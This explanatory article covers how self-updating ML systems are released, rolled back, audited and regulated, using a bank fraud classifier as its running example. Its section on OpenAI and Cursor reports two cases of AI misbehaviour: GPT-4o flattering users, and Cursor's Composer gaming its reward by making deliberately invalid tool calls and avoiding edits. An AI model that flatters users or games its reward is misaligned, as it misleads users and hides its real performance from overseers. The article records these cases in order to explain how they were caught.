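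It would be simpler for the bank to combine a week's changes into one candidate and test that, but it would then respond up to a week later. A good change in the group can also hide a bad one.

The third option is to release the new version gradually, to 1% of cards, then 10%, then all of them. The early stages can detect only large failures, and only if they include the customers who would be affected. Sardine AI's *Incorrect Very High Risk Evaluations* (2025) describes such a release at a company that scores users' sessions for fraud risk. A code change unrelated to drift made the system rate legitimate sessions as very risky. The company's software extended the release to everyone after 15 minutes, and a client reported the problem two minutes later.

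The partial release had not exposed the fault because clients with custom risk rules bypassed the faulty code. Sardine AI also had no alert for a sudden rise in the share of very risky sessions, a check that needs no labels.

### Release checks at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have both described updates that drew on user feedback. Neither is a clear example of a model adjusting itself in response to drift. People at OpenAI designed the update and approved its release, while Cursor trains and releases new versions in a continuous cycle without waiting for a drift signal.

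OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

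The update passed automated evaluations and a small trial with users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which was also part of the new reward. A larger sample would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The bank would make the same mistake if it trained a new model on customer complaints and then judged it by the number of complaints.

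The release started on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

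Cursor's updates are far more frequent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its training, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so the model learns to make one only if $p$ is above 25%.

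Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one in 100 led to a suggestion that a user accepted or rejected, the company could collect 14,700 cases in each of two groups in about ten minutes. A bigger problem than sample size is that these cases measure only whether users accept a suggestion immediately, and the code may turn out to be faulty later.

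By March 2026, Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours, after running tests to check that the new version was not significantly worse. Composer still learned to exploit its reward in two ways. The training system discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so on tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid requests and avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

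The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits of the reward are harder to hide in real use, because responses that would pass a benchmark are less likely to satisfy users who want to get work done. That holds only if the reward measures what users want, and here it didn't. Developers who release updates often therefore need to check trends over many versions as well as compare each version with the last.

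### Freezing, rollback and fallbacks

If a bad update gets through, the quickest response is to freeze the system, which stops further updates but keeps the current parameters. This is the right choice if the incoming labels look wrong and the model is still sound. If the model is already damaged, the bank needs to roll back to an earlier version. That version may be out of date, so rolling back makes sense only if it now makes fewer errors than the damaged one. The bank can compare their errors if it has kept the old version running in shadow.

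Rollback doesn't help if both versions depend on the same broken input. The bank then needs a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules based on the amount and country of each payment. The rules will make more mistakes, but they depend on fewer parts. Handing decisions to people works for unusual cases that need judgement, but if reviewers can check only 200 of 3,000 payments a day, the bank still has to decide in advance what happens to the other 2,800.

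Even a fallback can do harm if it starts at the wrong time. Sardine AI's system had a rule to block by default when a risk evaluation was missing. After the faulty release, the system checked for results before the evaluations had finished, so the rule treated legitimate sessions as dangerous.

A bot detector at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare comes closer to self-adjustment than the OpenAI case. Its machine-learning model uses a file listing the traits to examine in each request. Software regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it across the network to keep up with new kinds of bots. The updates ran on a timer, without a drift detector, and the system failed because of a database change, not because of anything the model had learned.

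The change on 18 November 2025 filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the programs that read it crashed. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so good and bad versions alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The main disruption lasted about three hours, until the engineers stopped the automatic updates and installed an older file.

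An older version of the software gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors. A monitor that counted only crashes would have missed this failure.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had started releasing such files to a small part of the network first, with health checks and automatic rollback. If the system can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if no old one is available. These measures work well for visibly broken files. But a learned update can have the right format and still contain bad parameters, so the health checks must also cover the model's decisions.

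### What a rollback leaves unchanged

Returning to an earlier model doesn't reverse the decisions that the bad one made. In February 2026, an updated rule for detecting suspicious links caused Microsoft's email service to quarantine legitimate messages. After correcting the rule, Microsoft still had to find and release those messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* reports that Microsoft told users it kept changing its criteria because phishing had become better at avoiding detection. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), dates the problem from 5 to 12 February but doesn't say whether a person or an automatic system had updated the rule.

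Recovery can also cause a surge in demand. After Cloudflare restored the old file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard for almost an hour. The bank could face a similar surge if thousands of customers retried blocked payments at once. It would also have to contact people whose payments it had wrongly refused, and it could not recover all the money it had sent to thieves.

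If fraud changed before the bad update, the old model faces the same change again once it is restored. Its errors can set off the same detector, which triggers the same update. Labels collected while the bad model was in use remain in the training data, and the detector may still hold averages and thresholds from that period. The bank should therefore restore the detector's settings together with the model and keep automatic updates off until someone has found the cause. It also has to correct or exclude the affected labels, which is possible only if it recorded which version made each decision.

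## Keeping a changing model auditable

Suppose the bank blocks a customer's €180 payment in March and the customer complains in May. The classifier updates itself every hour, so it has changed about 1,500 times in between. If staff run the payment through the current model, they learn only what the bank would decide now. To explain the March decision, the bank needs the parameters, threshold and mode in use at that moment, and the signal that had put the system into that mode.

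The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, calls an algorithm "locked" if it doesn't change and always gives the same result for the same input, according to *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*. Each saved version of the bank's classifier is locked in this sense, but the running system isn't, because the same payment can get a different answer an hour later.

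### Why current readings are not enough

Hysteresis makes a model's decision depend on earlier inputs. Suppose a bank's model enters cautious mode when its error rate rises above 14.5% and leaves when the rate falls below 11.5%. It blocks payments that score above 0.70 in standard mode and above 0.55 in cautious mode. If a disputed payment scored 0.62 when the latest error rate was 13%, the model blocked it only if it was already in cautious mode.

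If the last three error rates were 10%, 15% and 13%, the system was in cautious mode and blocked the payment. If they were 10%, 12% and 13%, it was in standard mode and would have let the payment through. The parameters, the payment and the latest error rate are the same in both cases. Without a record of the mode, an auditor has to work it out by searching back to the last error rate that was not between the two thresholds.

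Other parts of the system also carry information forward, such as a CUSUM detector, which keeps a running sum. An input such as "payments on this card in the past 24 hours" may have a different value if staff recompute it after late records arrive, so the bank has to store the inputs as the model received them.

An audit of one version also reveals little about later ones. If an auditor tests one version a month in detail, a fault that lasts a week has only about a 23% chance of affecting a tested version. Monthly tests can find lasting problems, but only a continuous record covers the roughly 700 versions between tests.

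### What to record

For each payment, the bank can store the time, the inputs, the score, the decision, the threshold, the mode and the version identifier. It also needs an entry for each update, like the invented example in the table.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version identifier | 4127, made from 4126 |
| Mode | Cautious, since 12 March at 06:00 |
| Trigger value | 60 errors in 400 payments (15%), against a limit of 14.5% |
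| Data used | Label batch 311, with 83 payments |
| Size of change | Threshold moved by 0.002; 0.4% of reference decisions changed |
| Test results | Reference error 10.1%; previous version 10.0%; validated version 9.9% |
| Approval | Automatic, under an update rule that the head of fraud approved on 2 February |
| Rollback point | Version 3800 |

The approval entry should be traceable to a person even when no one saw the update itself. The bank should also log alarms that led to no action and updates that failed their tests. If 20 harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An auditor who sees only the update that passed can't know how many were tried.

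### Snapshots and replay

A classifier with a million parameters takes up 4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing a copy of every hourly version takes about 35 gigabytes a year, so the bank can keep them all. A model with a billion parameters would need about 35 terabytes. To use less storage, the bank could save a snapshot of the larger model every week, which takes about 208 gigabytes a year, and keep the data for the updates in between. To recover a particular version, staff would load the last snapshot before it and repeat up to 167 updates.

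Replaying a model's updates requires the same data in the same order, the same software and the same random numbers. Even then the result may differ slightly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and later updates can magnify the difference.

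The bank can check a replay by storing a hash of each model version, a short code computed from all its parameters. If the replayed version has the same hash, it is almost certainly identical to the original. A replay that produces a different hash may still be accurate enough to resolve the complaint. A score of 0.6200001 instead of 0.62 doesn't change a decision made at a threshold of 0.55, though an equally small difference could change the decision for a payment whose score is right at the threshold.

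### Tampering, privacy and deletion

Hashes can also expose changes to the log. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th record and $H$ the hash function. Each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},r_i).$$

If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An insider with full access could recompute them all, so the bank should send the latest hash every day to an outside auditor, whose copy the insider can't change. The hashes protect records only after the bank has written them, so they won't show whether the system logged the wrong mode.

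A log detailed enough for replay contains a lot of personal data. Replacing card numbers with hashes gives little protection. In a 16-digit number, the first six digits may identify the bank and the last is a check digit, which leaves a billion possibilities that a computer can try quickly. Using a key in the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Data-protection law may also require the bank to delete a customer's records. If an update used those records, staff can't replay it exactly once they are gone. Before deleting them, the bank could save a full snapshot of the model's parameters as they stood after each affected update, so that staff can restore the model without a replay. However, the snapshots may still reflect the deleted payments, and whether the bank may keep them is a separate legal question.

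The bank can delete a customer's data without breaking the log if it encrypts each customer's records with a separate key and computes the hash chain from the encrypted records. To delete the data, it destroys that customer's key. Nobody can then read the records, but the hashes still match.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

The distance between two sets of parameters is easy to record but a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Even a small parameter change can alter many decisions, and some large changes have no effect on the output. For example, if one unit of a neural network computes $v\max(0,wx)$ from an input $x$, changing $w$ from 2 to 20 and $v$ from 3 to 0.3 moves the parameters a distance of about 18 but leaves the output the same for every $x$.

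Running every version of the model on a fixed reference set directly measures how its decisions change. The bank uses the same 10,000 payments each time, never trains on them, and stores the scores. At four bytes per score, a year of hourly runs takes up only 350 megabytes.

The comparison should count changes in both directions. If an update blocks 50 payments that the old version allowed and allows 50 that the old version blocked, the number of blocked payments stays the same although 100 decisions have changed. Small groups also need separate attention. If no decision changes in a random set of 10,000 payments, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of similar payments would get a different decision. For a group with only 100 payments in the set, the bank can be 95% confident only that the share is below 3%.

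### How acceptable updates add up

Even a complete record is of little use if the approval rule compares each update only with the one before it, because small losses can then accumulate, a problem called bio-creep. If the rule allows each update to add half a percentage point to the bank's error rate, 20 updates could raise that rate from 10% to 20%.

In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon judged models by sensitivity, the share of ill patients correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly identified. A new model was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

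In one simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from step to step. Each step was acceptable under the rule, but every two consecutive steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the first model.
- **Blind** approves every change.
- **Reset** compares each candidate with the last approved model.
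- **Baseline** compares it with the first model.
- **BAC** requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any 15 time steps.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but allows more approvals after a model has proved better than earlier ones.

Under BAC, each candidate's tests use up part of the permitted error, which becomes available again once those tests leave the 15-step window. The policy tests a candidate against the oldest approved model first and stops at the first failure. This order allows many comparisons without raising the chance of a bad approval.

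The table gives sensitivity in percent, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Candidates get steadily worse: final value | Candidates improve, then alternate: final value | Candidates improve quickly: average over the run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
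| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Reset allowed the most bio-creep in the first case but did best in the second. Baseline had the opposite problem, because once the models had improved, the first one was so easy to beat that Baseline kept approving worse versions. BAC and BABR avoided both failures. When every candidate was a large improvement, they averaged 3 to 4 points below Blind because they were more cautious, though all the updating policies ended that simulation at about 80%.

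These results depend on a stable population. In another simulation, each candidate was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some candidates at those times, and average specificity under BAC was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the fixed model. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of the models stays roughly constant before using either policy. This seriously restricts the use of these policies in systems built to handle drift, where a new model may be better only because of a temporary change.

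*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees require independent data from one unchanging distribution, and seeks approval policies that control errors when the distribution shifts.

### Rules for medical devices

The FDA has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that a manufacturer submits with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan covers the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

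If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

A similar plan for the bank might allow hourly updates as long as the threshold stays within 0.05 of its validated value. It might also name the tests each update must pass and describe what happens if the labels are wrong. An auditor could then check thousands of updates against one document. But a plan that compared each version only with the one before it would still permit bio-creep.

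China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the agency doesn't allow devices to learn while in use. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data without a new submission if its performance does not differ significantly from that of the last registered version.

Comparing a new model with the registered version stops small losses from adding up unnoticed. But if the model passes whenever its loss is not statistically significant, testing it on fewer cases makes it easier to pass. With 500 test cases per version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would not be significant at the usual 5% level. It would be safer to set a fixed limit on the loss and test enough cases to show that the new model stays within it.

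### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 43 exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment, much as the FDA's plans do.

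None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The list explicitly excludes the detection of financial fraud, so the bank's classifier would normally fall outside these rules even after they start.

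### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on models in banking, which had applied since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, which would include a fraud classifier.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends validating a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards, and keeping a model inventory and adequate documentation. How often a bank revalidates a model should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance has no specific rules for models that update themselves, so a bank has to decide whether an hourly update counts as a new model, a change to an existing one, or normal operation.

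The guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical theory behind them. A bank might therefore validate the classifier but overlook the rule that switches modes, even though that rule can decide the outcome, as in the disputed payment. The guidance does recommend assessing how models interact, which is a good reason to audit the whole system.

Regulators will not criticize banks solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

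### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to approve a system that learns in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers of learned AI can collect data in service and release new versions, but each version needs its own safety assurance. Learning AI can't be assured version by version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

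The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, limited its March 2024 guidance to models that are frozen when it approves them. In June 2026 it released a proposed new version that also covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The announcement (EASA, 2026) doesn't mention learning in operation.

### What fixed versions cost

Most auditing tasks are easier when model versions are fixed. An auditor can test the same model that made the decisions, and can investigate a customer's complaint without replaying updates to reconstruct the model. But *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes a dilemma for medical regulators: approving adaptive systems may expose patients to risks that develop later, while approving only locked ones limits the benefits of learning.

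For the bank, a known fault that adds 3 percentage points to the error rate causes 90 extra errors a day, or about 5,000 if a corrected version takes eight weeks to validate. An automatic update that raises the error rate by the same amount and goes unnoticed for eight weeks causes just as many. Automatic updates are therefore easier to justify where the world changes often, labels arrive quickly and the bank can reverse its mistakes.

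Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy approves changes in between. A model updated hourly would go through about 17,500 versions in two years. The bank would do better to review the model every three months, and sooner if the live model differs from the last reviewed version on more than an agreed share of the reference payments.
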